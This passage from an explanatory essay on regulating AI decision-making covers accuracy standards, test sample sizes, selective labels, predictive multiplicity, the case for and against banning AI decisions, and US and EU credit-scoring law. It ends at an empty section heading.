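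Error rates in credit decisions are less stable because the default rate changes with the economy. If one applicant in ten would default, a bank that approves everyone barely meets a limit of one wrong decision in ten. With the same policy, it would easily meet the limit in a better year and far exceed it in a recession.

A comparison with humans or with other systems avoids this problem if all are tested on the same cases, since a difficult year makes the task harder for all of them. Schnurr proposes combining the two comparisons. The minimum accuracy would be the human average, or that of an existing non-AI system if it is better and in common use. Where other AI systems already do the task well, the provider would have to compare its system with those too, but only with a level of accuracy that has existed for a reasonable time and is not exceptional. Otherwise one company's breakthrough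 could suddenly make its competitors' products illegal. A system below the minimum could still be allowed if its provider proved that the benefits to society outweighed the risks.

Schnurr wrote the proposal for CERRE, a European think tank, in a project supported by members including Amazon and Microsoft. It is a recommendation, and the Act does not mention human accuracy as a minimum. The proposal gives "appropriate" a meaning that an authority could check. It also makes the limit stricter as technology improves, whereas lawmakers would have to keep revising a fixed number to achieve this.

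It is hard to decide which humans to use as the benchmark. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether a system should match the average person or the best one, and whether on one metric or all of them. The answer may depend on the system's role. They argue that software that replaces dermatologists' yearly checks of high-risk patients should be better than dermatologists. Software that only adds a check for people who would otherwise rely on a general practitioner could be useful with lower accuracy. Others might demand more of a machine than of a person because the machine's decisions are harder to contest.

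### How many cases a test needs

A test on a sample can mislead by luck, so a rule also has to specify how much confidence it requires. Suppose the law demands an error rate below 1%, and a tester wants 95% confidence that a system complies. A system that errs exactly 1% of the time has a 99% chance of getting any one case right. Its chance of getting *n* random cases right in a row is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. The tester needs this chance to be no more than 5%:

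(1 − 0.01)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

The test therefore needs 299 cases with no errors. For a limit of 0.1%, the same calculation gives 2,995. As a rule of thumb, the number of cases is three divided by the limit.

This test rarely approves a bad system, but it also rejects many good ones. A system that errs 0.5% of the time, half the legal limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a mistake. The tester can allow one error if the sample grows to 473 cases, but the same system would still pass only about 32% of the time. Allowing two errors requires 628 cases. Systems close to the limit need far larger tests. If the limit were 10%, a system that errs 9% of the time would need more than 2,000 cases to have an even chance of showing that it is below the limit.

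Testers need many more applicants to check a limit for a small group. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, a tester needs about 15,000 applicants to find 299 of its members. A limit on one type of error can require many more. To show that the bank misses fewer than 1% of the group members who would default, the tester needs 299 such members. If one in ten group members would default, that takes about 150,000 applicants. A large bank may have that many, but a small lender or an employer filling a few dozen jobs does not.

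All of this assumes that the cases are a random sample and independent of one another. Ten photographs of one mole are not ten independent cases, and thousands of loans from the same boom may fail together when it ends. Repeated testing also weakens the evidence. A system that errs exactly 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 tests on fresh samples. A provider can also design a product to do well only in the test, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions. So a useful error limit also needs rules on who picks the sample and how often a provider may retake the test.

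### Outcomes that nobody sees

Even a very large sample does not help if nobody knows the right answers. A bank, for example, never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*, where a "label" is the recorded outcome that a prediction should match. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) describes the same problem in hiring, where an employer cannot observe how rejected applicants would have performed, and in bail, where a court cannot observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

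The gap is large enough to make an error limit unenforceable. Suppose a bank uses the strict credit system, which refuses 160 of 1,000 applicants. Of the 840 it approves, 20 default, and the bank can count those errors. But it doesn't know how many of the 160 refusals were wrong, so the total could be anywhere from 20 errors (2%), if none were, to 180 (18%), if all were. The true rate in the invented example is 10%, but the bank's records don't show that, so an inspector could not tell whether the bank met a limit of one wrong decision in ten.

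Measuring accuracy only on the applicants the bank approved leaves out the people it may have wrongly rejected. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that such tests systematically misrepresent how accurate and fair lending algorithms are across all applicants. The strict system looks excellent on this measure because nearly 98% of the people it approves repay.

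*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes that in criminal justice, re-arrests and missed court dates are recorded only for defendants who were released. The paper finds the same problem in child protection, where agencies see some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for the cases they chose to investigate.

Statisticians can narrow the range only by making assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two that together allow a single estimate. The first is that people with the same recorded details have the same chance of a good outcome whether or not they were approved. The second is that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. A loan officer breaks the first assumption by refusing someone over an impression from the interview that is not in the data. A bank that automatically refuses everyone below a certain income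 breaks the second.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that the usual statistical corrections often fail even if the records contain everything the decision-maker knew. It suggests filling the gap in the data with the experts' own decisions where these are consistent. For those cases, however, the system's score depends on agreeing with the experts, who may all have been wrong.

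Chen and colleagues use disagreement between decision-makers. If a bank assigns similar applicants to a strict officer and a generous one, the generous officer approves some people the strict one would have refused. Whether those people repay their loans shows whether the strict officer was too cautious. The method provides little evidence about people every officer refuses.

The most direct solution is an experiment. A bank could approve a random sample of the people it would normally refuse and see how many repay. This would cost money, and some of those borrowers would end up with debts they cannot pay, but a regulator could require it on a small scale. Releasing defendants at random would be much harder to justify.

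Selective labels also weaken human parity as a standard. The comparison above assumed that loan officers get 150 of 1,000 applications wrong, but a real bank wouldn't know this number, because it doesn't learn whether the applicants its officers refused would have repaid either. A ban on AI lending removes the need to measure the system, but lawmakers would need the same missing data to know whether the ban makes decisions better or worse.

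### Checks after release

Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout a system's lifecycle, so one successful test is not enough. Under Article 9, the provider must keep reviewing the risks, using data it collects after release. Deployers must also monitor the system. Schnurr considers this essential because new risks can emerge in use, the population can change, and testing for every possible problem in advance would cost too much. Deployers will usually notice trouble first, so he wants them to report it to the provider even when it is less serious than the incidents companies must legally report.

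Monitoring has the same weaknesses as testing, with added delays. A bank that receives 1,000 applications a month gets about 20 from a group that makes up 2% of applicants. It would need 15 months to collect 299 of them, and then more time to see who repays. By then the economy or the system may have changed. Monitoring also detects bad loans much more easily than wrongful refusals, so the bank may refuse more people. The additional wrongful refusals will not appear in its figures.

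Systems that keep learning can make this worse. If a credit system refuses nearly everyone in a district, it receives almost no new evidence that people there repay, so there is little to correct its predictions. Article 15 requires providers to eliminate or reduce such feedback loops "as far as possible" where biased outputs may influence later inputs, but again sets no numerical limit.

### Same error rate, different people

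Even if a regulator solved these problems and established that two credit systems each get exactly 10% of decisions wrong, the systems could still treat the same applicant differently. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) examines this phenomenon, called *predictive multiplicity*. Developers can usually build many models with similar overall accuracy that disagree about individuals, because small choices about data and design change which people each model gets wrong.

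Two versions of the strict system could each wrongly refuse 80 good borrowers and approve 20 who default, but make these mistakes about entirely different people. They would then disagree about 200 of the 1,000 applicants, so one in five would get a different answer if the bank had installed the other version, even though both versions have the same error rates. In general, two systems with the same error rate can disagree about at most twice that share of cases. Cutting the error rate to 1% would limit the disagreement to 2%, so a tight performance standard does reduce this kind of arbitrariness.

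Frohnapfel and colleagues propose a *conflict ratio*, which measures how much models of comparable accuracy disagree about a particular person. The provider trains many such models and counts how many give each answer. The ratio is the smaller count divided by the total, so it ranges from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they are evenly split. If 70 of 100 models would approve a loan applicant and 30 would refuse, the ratio is 0.3. A bank could send applicants with high ratios to a loan officer.

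The measure depends on how the provider builds the comparison models. In one experiment, the researchers created artificial data in which half the cases could be classified no better than by guessing, so the true conflict ratio for those cases was 0.5. When they trained 10,000 decision trees, a simple type of model, on a single dataset, the trees agreed far too often. Training each tree on a different random resample of the data revealed much more of the conflict, even with only 200 trees. A similar experiment, which used US census survey data to predict whether people had jobs, also found the least disagreement when every model was trained on the same sample.

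The researchers defined comparable accuracy generously. In the employment experiment, the best model was right about 77.6% of the time, and they included models up to ten percentage points less accurate. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from models that a careful provider would have rejected. Models can also agree and still be wrong, since they may all have learned the same mistake from the same biased records.

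Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that conflict ratios could help providers comply with the Act, because Annex IV mentions accuracy for "specific persons". But the full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a provider may argue that group figures are enough. The researchers acknowledge that the Act does not explain how to choose the individuals, and that their proposal would require more of deployers than the law now does. Under the current Act, a bank may be able to show that its system is accurate on average without telling a refused applicant whether an equally accurate system would have approved the loan.

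## Can accuracy alone justify letting AI decide?

The simplest argument for letting AI decide is that it would make fewer mistakes. If loan officers get 10% of decisions wrong and an AI system gets 6% wrong, banning the system would lead to 400 more errors in every 10,000 decisions.

Two American law professors have made this kind of argument about government decisions. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, finds that machine learning will often make fewer errors of both kinds than people on tasks that either could do. Coglianese agrees in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review. He writes that if machines do better on the dimensions that matter, there is at least a prima facie case against a right to a worse human decision.

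### How much doubt justifies a ban?

The 6% figure may be wrong. Let *q* be the chance that the system's true error rate is 20%, which leaves a chance of 1 − *q* that it really is 6%. The expected error rate, in per cent, is then:

6(1 − q) + 20q = 6 + 14q

This equals the loan officers' 10% when q is 4/14, or about 29%. If the chance of the bad case is higher than that, the ban has fewer expected errors. The break-even point moves with each of the three rates:

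| Human error rate | System's claimed rate | System's rate in the bad case | Ban has fewer expected errors if the chance of the bad case exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 20% | 29% |
| 10% | 2% | 20% | 44% |
| 10% | 6% | 50% | 9% |
| 15% | 6% | 20% | 64% |

As an AI system improves, it takes more doubt about its reliability to justify a ban, although less doubt is enough if the system could fail very badly. The human error rate on the same decisions matters just as much, and a bank rarely knows what that rate is.

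Doubts of this size are realistic. Epic, a large US health technology company, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues recount in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) that the company claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but a 2021 study found 0.63. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* adds that the tool missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. Failures like this attract attention, though, so they don't show how often developers' figures are so far off.

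Doubt can also justify a trial instead of a ban. If the chance of the bad case is 40%, the system would make an expected 1,160 errors over 10,000 decisions and the loan officers 1,000, so a ban looks better than permission. In a trial, the system would decide only the first 1,000 applications, after which a regulator would learn its true error rate and withdraw it if the rate is 20%. There would be 1,100 errors in the bad case and 600 in the good case, so the expected number is 800. The trial is therefore better than the ban, provided that the regulator can see the errors and society can tolerate the ones made during the trial.

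### Errors that do more harm than others

The case for a trial of AI is weaker when its errors cause irreversible harm. Someone jailed because of an error cannot get those weeks back, whereas a bank can reconsider a rejected loan application the next month.

Two kinds of error can also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose an agency decides 10,000 claims for emergency aid, with these results:

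| Decider | People wrongly refused | People wrongly paid | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| AI system | 500 | 100 | 600 |

The system makes 400 fewer errors than the officials, with 600 fewer wrongful payments but 200 more wrongful refusals. It does more harm than the officials if a wrongful refusal is more than three times as harmful as a wrongful payment. For example, if a wrongful payment counts as 1 and a wrongful refusal as 5, the total harm is 2,600 for the system and 2,200 for the officials.

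One response is to limit AI to the less harmful decision. *AllotNet* (2026), which describes a model for allocating humanitarian aid, lets the system build a queue for human review, but it "may not reject anyone on its own." The reasoning is that automation should advance quickly where a mistake means a wasted trip, but slowly where someone could lose their aid. Huq warns that human review of only one type of result can spread errors unevenly. If the budget is fixed, paying the wrong person may also leave someone needier without help, so the two errors may be closer in harm than they seem.

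Risk tools may fall far short of the accuracy needed to justify detention. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) describes a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. They concluded from the answers that even short detention does grave harm, that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and that no existing risk tool could identify people who pose such a risk.

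A lawmaker can accept all this and still compare total errors by weighing them instead of just counting them. Other objections are harder to include in this comparison. Some concern faults that a better system might not have, such as opacity, and a ban based on those faults should end once they are fixed. Only an objection that would still apply to a system with no errors can support a permanent ban.

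### Predicting individual futures

Wang and colleagues object to *predictive optimization*, their term for using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then deciding how to treat the person based on that prediction. Examples include a college that selects applicants by their predicted first-year grades and a bank that uses machine learning to predict default. The term doesn't cover a college that admits everyone above a certain test score, or one that trains a model to imitate its admissions officers.

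They argue that any such system is illegitimate by default unless its developer can justify it. They want to reverse the current burden of proof, which requires critics to show that each new system does harm, and they provide 27 questions for developers to answer before anyone uses a system.

The researchers reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 possible examples. They then chose eight that had serious consequences, were widespread and still in use, and had enough documentation to examine. The eight systems predict pretrial risk, child maltreatment, job performance, school dropout, creditworthiness, suicide, medical risk and life insurance risk. The researchers tested each against seven flaws:

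| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision | Higher bail for someone who seems likely to reoffend can make reoffending more likely |
| Developers predict a stand-in for what matters | A health tool predicted patients' costs instead of their needs |
| The training data differ from the people the system judges | Some places used a pretrial tool although their rate of violent reoffending was less than a tenth of the rate in its data |
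| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Even with thousands of facts about each child, complex models predicted children's well-being about as poorly as simple ones |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | If two groups have different base rates, a score that means the same risk in both cannot also give them equal false positive rates |
| Proper appeals use up the savings from automation | A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, many because of incorrect data that they had no way to challenge |
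| People adapt to the system | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have given patients less reason to protect their kidneys, since failure at a younger age improved their chances |

The researchers found some evidence for all 56 combinations of system and flaw. They rated it as concrete in 22 and as partial or circumstantial in the other 34, often because it came from a similar system or from their own analysis. Two much-studied systems, COMPAS (a risk score that US courts use) and a child-protection tool in Pennsylvania, account for 12 of the 22. They blame secrecy and a lack of research for the gaps in the evidence. They also drew the flaws from past controversies, so the results are weaker evidence about systems that have caused none.

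The best reply is to ask what would replace the system. Judges and loan officers also make predictions from poor data, and their errors are unequal too. The usual alternative to both is a fixed rule, such as an income limit for a benefit. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, whose work Wang and colleagues discuss, point out that such rules tend to be crude and have vague goals, and that officials seldom test whether they work.

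The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his colleagues go further, arguing that many policy problems need only a good prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know whether it will rain, and carrying it won't change the weather. One of their examples is withholding hip and knee replacements from patients who would probably die too soon to benefit. According to Wang and colleagues, replacing the 10% of recipients most likely to die would avoid 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, nearly four for each operation avoided. The model also does not account for how much each patient would gain from the surgery.

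Some programmes built on predictions have nevertheless worked. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which data-informed advising raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. But a study of Wisconsin's system for predicting school dropout suggested it had little or no benefit. The Georgia trial measured whether students did better, which is more useful to a lawmaker than the accuracy of the predictions.

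Better data, local testing and proper appeals could reduce several of the seven flaws. Wang and colleagues reply that such repairs would make these systems less cheap and simple, and so less attractive, but that is an objection about cost. Two flaws would probably remain, because some of the future is unpredictable and unequal base rates force a choice between measures of fairness. But these problems also affect human predictions, so they are reasons to rely less on prediction of any kind.

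The paper suggests ways to do that. A college could hold a lottery among all applicants who meet a minimum standard. Governments could set public categories, as the United States did when COVID-19 vaccines were scarce. Health workers went first partly because of their risk and partly to recognize their service, and people could understand and debate the order. A model that ranked everyone by their risk of death would have left out service.

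"Illegitimate by default" is therefore a presumption, and its strength depends on how the system is used. The researchers hold governments to a higher standard than private firms. They also demand more when people have no alternative, when the consequences are severe, or when the decision imposes a burden. They have little objection to a travel agency predicting who wants a holiday. They also accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harms.

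### Reasons and appeals

Even an accurate system makes some wrong decisions, and the people affected may want to know why and to challenge the result. Huq retells the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman denied federal housing assistance because of an error in an automated background check. The error was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it.

European law gives people some protection against this. Besides the GDPR's rights to human intervention and to contest a decision, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points to Article 86 of the AI Act. When a significant decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as a credit score, the person affected can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, want an individual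 right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to rules that govern systems as a whole.

Huq replies that human review can create more errors than it removes, a result he calls "undue process". Suppose a reviewer checks all 10,000 decisions of the system that errs in 6% of cases. The reviewer corrects half of the 600 errors but wrongly overturns 5% of the 9,400 correct decisions. That removes 300 errors and adds 470, so the total rises to 770. Huq cites evidence that officials often reduce accuracy when they override risk scores.

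The result changes if the reviewer sees only appeals. Suppose 500 people appeal and 200 of them have been wrongly decided against. With the same skill, the reviewer corrects 100 errors and introduces 15 new ones, so the total number of errors falls to 515. Appeals can therefore reduce errors even when general review increases them, provided that people with good cases are more likely to appeal.

Huq would prefer to spend the money on audits, since a fault that harmed one applicant has probably harmed others. Instead of a right to a human decision, he tentatively suggests a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", one based on sound data and consistent with due process, privacy and equality. But an audit may come too late for someone who needs housing now. Huq compares such errors to the wrongful convictions that any criminal justice system must tolerate. The comparison is limited because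 people convicted of crimes can usually appeal.

Huq also doubts that people have a general right to reasons from a human. Police stop people in the street without explanation, and the US Supreme Court declines to hear cases without explanation. A human decision doesn't necessarily respect a person's dignity either. An official who sums up a claimant in a few minutes may be hostile, and some people would rather not have a stranger examine their failings. Coglianese thinks people may one day demand a right to machine decisions instead.

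A human signature on a ruling does not guarantee that the person who signed it reasoned through the case. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses Nevada's plan to have generative AI draft rulings on contested unemployment benefits. A human referee would review and sign each draft, and the state hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A claimant might get fuller written reasons than before even though the referee had hardly thought about the case.

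Some defenders of human involvement have also given up on the current right to a human decision. *The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) concludes that Article 22 of the GDPR "has failed on all counts", from accuracy to dignity. The paper proposes involving people before and after automated decisions, and in overseeing them, instead of relying on a person when each decision is made.

Better systems and institutions could meet most demands for explanations and appeals. Narayanan imagines a "street-level algorithm" that explains its decisions, accepts evidence that its data are wrong and passes unfamiliar cases to a person. In August 2025 he thought such systems were not close. A lack of explanations and appeals is a good reason to ban a particular system now, but not a future one that provides them.

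### Punishing people for what they might do

COMPAS became notorious in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that its false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Narayanan asks whether it would be just to use COMPAS to decide who stays in jail before trial if ProPublica had found no difference.

Narayanan argues that calling an algorithm fair because its error rates are equal is "effectively a category error", since fairness is a property of the whole decision system: the court, its procedures, the options open to it and what happens to the defendant. Equal error rates would not give defendants a way to appeal or show whether the state should jail people for crimes it expects them to commit. Narayanan does not settle that last question, but he thinks the focus on bias has drawn attention away from it.

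Critics object that preventive detention treats people as dangers to manage instead of as agents who can choose to obey the law. The AI Act's ban on predicting crime solely from a profile draws on a similar idea. Perfect accuracy would not remove the objection, because defendants would still be detained for crimes they had not yet committed.

Huq replies that governments already act on general statistics, as when they require seat belts or vaccinations, and he sees no obvious reason why bail and parole should be different. He adds that a machine can use evidence about the individual, and a judge doesn't have to. One answer to the first point is that a seat belt law imposes the same small burden on everyone, whereas detention imposes a heavy one on a single person.

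Huq does see a difference when the question is what someone has already done. If a laptop's screen is blue 90% of the time, its owner can infer while away that it is probably blue, but would infer the same if it were red. A friend who walks past and sees blue has evidence that depends on the screen's actual colour. If courts convicted people on evidence like the owner's, good behaviour would not protect anyone from conviction, and the law would lose much of its power to deter. Huq regards this as a problem for the state more than a wrong to the individual, and notes that governments mostly use machine learning to make predictions.

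No improvement in AI would answer the objection to preventive punishment, but a human judge who jails someone on a hunch about the future commits the same wrong, if it is one. A consistent rule would forbid all detention based on prediction, whether a person or a machine makes the prediction. Banning only AI might still make such detention less common. As Huq notes, automation reduces the resources needed for each use of a state power, and requiring a human decision slows its use.

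### Who is entitled to decide?

Suppose you have an excellent record as an investor and your friend is hopeless with money. You would make better decisions about your friend's finances, but that does not entitle you to make them. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, use this example to separate how well someone uses power from whether they are entitled to it. They criticise Wang and colleagues for conflating the two. If a system is called illegitimate because it is inaccurate, unfair and inefficient, readers may conclude that fixing those faults would make it legitimate. Wang and colleagues do say, however, that accuracy, fairness and efficiency are necessary for legitimacy, not sufficient.

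Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz, reject the separation. They hold that power is legitimate if it serves the right ends at least as well as any feasible alternative. This view is close to the argument from accuracy, but it has a broader idea of what counts as doing well.

Stone and Mittelstadt consider three other sources of legitimacy. Consent must be informed and voluntary, but many people do not know a system is judging them, and a defendant cannot choose a different court. Public reason, an idea associated with John Rawls, requires a justification that no reasonable citizen would reject. That standard may work for basic rights, but reasonable people disagree about how many wrongful detentions are worth one prevented crime. Stone and Mittelstadt are most hopeful about democratic authorisation, which gives each citizen equal influence over who holds power.

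Stone and Mittelstadt do not think every use of AI needs fresh approval. A lender that already has the right to set loan terms may keep that right when it automates the decision. But when a court adopts COMPAS, the company that designed it gains influence over who goes to jail. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich objects that AI creates no new need for legitimacy when institutions that already coerce people use it. Stone and Mittelstadt answer that the people affected are now subject to a new party or to a different kind of power.

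Legislation might give an AI system the authority to decide, but greater accuracy would not. If a parliament openly authorises a system and sets the weight of each type of error, it answers much of the objection that the system lacks authority. That objection therefore supports a ban that lasts until lawmakers decide otherwise.

A deeper objection is that machines are by nature unsuited to making some decisions, whoever authorises their use. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) argues that people think longer about serious choices because mistakes can weigh on their conscience. Giving such choices to a machine without subjective experience "seems like cheating" and lets its operators avoid guilt. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, likewise hold that decisions about people involve "special emotional and moral considerations", which people overlook when they argue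 for AI by pointing to human error.

If conscience matters because it makes people careful, accuracy is a good answer to the objection that AI lacks one, since the purpose of care is to prevent errors. The objection survives only if it matters in itself that the decider can understand what it is doing to someone and answer for it. Huq suspects that the wish for a human decider may be little more than an aesthetic preference, and that what seems dehumanising now may seem ordinary to our children. But such a preference may be enough to support a legal right. Shany (2023) finds that lawmakers have relied on broad political support, among other things, to justify new human rights.

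The objection is weak for loans. A refusal means that the bank expects to lose money, and the bank can answer for it whether or not an officer made the decision. The objection is much stronger for criminal guilt and sentencing, where the decision also condemns someone on behalf of the community. Even Huq allows that machines may be unsuited to decisions that mainly serve to assign blame. A permanent ban on AI is easiest to defend for these criminal decisions, although the number of extra errors it causes will grow if AI keeps improving and judges do not.

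## What has regulation of credit decisions shown?

Lenders have scored applicants by computer for decades, and neither the United States nor the EU has banned the practice. Lawmakers have instead set rules on what can go into a score, what lenders must tell applicants they refuse, and how banks should check their models. Almost none of these rules limits how often a lender may be wrong.

### Reasons for a refusal

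When an American bank refuses a loan application, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it, generally give the bank 30 days to tell the applicant. The bank must state its main reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The reasons must be specific, such as "your debts are too high for your income" rather than "you did not meet our internal standards".

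Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a bank that used a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects people's borrowing records, must also name the bureau. It must disclose any credit score it relied on and the main factors that lowered it. The applicant can then get a free copy of her report and dispute mistakes, which the bureau must usually investigate within 30 days.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy", but that means accuracy about the past. A report can list every debt correctly and still lead to a bad prediction of whether the applicant will repay. She can prove that the bureau confused her with someone else, but if the bank turns her down because it misjudged her, she has no way to show that she would have repaid.

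### Banned inputs

Regulation B forbids lenders from counting race, colour, religion, national origin, sex or marital status against an applicant. These rules ban practices and do not measure errors.

A lender may include age in a credit score only if the scoring system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", and it may not mark people down for being 62 or older. The system must be based on data about past applicants, and the lender must validate it with accepted statistical methods and revalidate it periodically. The rule sets no minimum accuracy, but a lender needs evidence that the system predicts creditworthiness before using age. A general-purpose chatbot would probably fail this test, since nobody developed it to judge creditworthiness.

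### Disparate impact

A lender can obey every ban on inputs and still refuse one group far more often than another. Under *disparate impact* doctrine, this can be illegal even if the lender did not intend it. A complainant first shows that a policy harms a protected group more than others. The lender can answer that the policy meets a legitimate business need. The complainant can still win by showing that a different policy would meet that need with less disparity.

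To look for a different policy, developers of an AI model train many versions of it, dropping some inputs or giving them less weight. They compare the versions on accuracy and on *impact ratio*, which is one group's approval rate divided by the rate of the most approved group. Suppose a bank's model has an AUC of 0.850 and approves 85% of white applicants and 68% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.80. Another version has an AUC of 0.848 and approves 84% and 73%, a ratio of 0.87. The bank would struggle to justify keeping the first version. But US law has never specified how much accuracy a lender must give up for a better ratio.

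An impact ratio compares groups' approval rates, so it cannot show which refusals were mistakes. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2023 US lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants for one common type of home loan. If everyone else counts as approved, the impact ratio is 0.89, which looks fairly equal even though lenders refused Black applicants nearly three times as often. Part of the gap may reflect differences in credit scores. *The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States* reports a median score of 743 for white Americans and 604 for Black Americans. But Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that disparities remain after researchers account for credit score, income, debt and loan size.

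Lenders also need to know applicants' race to calculate the ratio. Federal law requires them to collect it for mortgages, but Regulation B generally forbids them from asking about it for other loans, so analysts often estimate it from surnames and addresses.

### The federal retreat and the Earnest case

In April 2025 President Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact as far as the law allowed. A year later the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, removed the doctrine from the rule. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that the bureau had never before taken the position that the 1974 Act does not authorise disparate impact claims. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most opposing the change, and adopted it as proposed. The change took effect on 21 July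 2026.

KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains that the CFPB based its argument on wording, concluding that discrimination "on the basis of" a trait does not refer to the effects of an action. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* warns that courts may disagree. Deliberate discrimination is still illegal. The Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 2015, also covers home loans but not car loans.

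States can still act under their own laws. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company that used AI models to decide who got loans and on what terms. The state Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact and trained them on arbitrary human decisions (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). A model trained that way learns to reproduce those decisions rather than predict who will repay.

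One of Earnest's models used the average default rate of borrowers from the applicant's college. The office alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest also automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status, and allegedly sent notices with inaccurate reasons. It agreed to drop the college variable and the immigration rule, adopt written policies for AI and report regularly to the state.

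The settlement bans two practices and imposes management-based duties, but the terms the office announced include no maximum error rate. An error limit could even have discouraged Earnest from dropping the college variable, if that variable helped predict repayment.

### What bank supervisors check

Bank supervisors come closest to measuring error, because a bank that misjudges its borrowers can fail. The Federal Reserve's 2011 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* told banks to validate their models and compare predictions with results. If a model gives a class of borrowers a 2% chance of default and 4% of them default, the bank can see that something is wrong. The guidance also recommended "effective challenge", in which objective experts criticise a model and get it changed. It warned that even an accurate model can be risky if a bank misuses it.

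Three federal agencies replaced the 2011 guidance in April 2026. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), regulates national banks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin keeps the advice on validation and on checking outcomes, but adds that supervisors will not criticize a bank for ignoring the guidance. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models.

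The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. It therefore applies to a bank that scores an applicant with a conventional model but not to one that asks a chatbot about the same applicant. A separate framework from the OCC (2026) covers some of the excluded uses. It helps examiners evaluate how banks use "Super Intelligence" in activities including credit decisions, and has sections on testing, performance monitoring and human control.

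### Scores and explanations in Europe

The EU's Court of Justice has mainly had to decide who is responsible for a credit score. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the Court held that producing a score is a solely automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's interpretation, the applicant would have little protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the bureau would deny having made a decision.

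The judgment makes it harder for lenders to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a loan officer. If officers refuse almost everyone with a low score, the score counts as the decision. The test is how much influence the score has. Lenders have good reason to follow a very accurate score, so such a score is more likely to come under the rule.

The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case (C-203/22) began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, in a form an ordinary person can understand. A complex formula is not enough. One suitable method is to explain how different personal data would have changed the outcome. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the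 information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

The Consumer Credit Directive, which bans the use of social-network data, has applied since 20 November 2026. It requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about a borrower's income, expenses and other finances to check whether the borrower can repay. If a lender uses automated processing for this check, the borrower can ask for an explanation and a human review.

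The AI Act's high-risk duties for credit scoring take effect on 2 December 2027. They cover scores for individuals but not companies, and the leasing trade body Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* notes that they exclude systems for detecting financial fraud. A system that blocks an application as suspected fraud can therefore fall outside duties that would apply if it rated the applicant a poor risk, even though the applicant is denied the loan either way. The 2026 amendments make it easier to look for discrimination because, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. American lenders often have to guess such data.

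### Who gains from a more accurate model?

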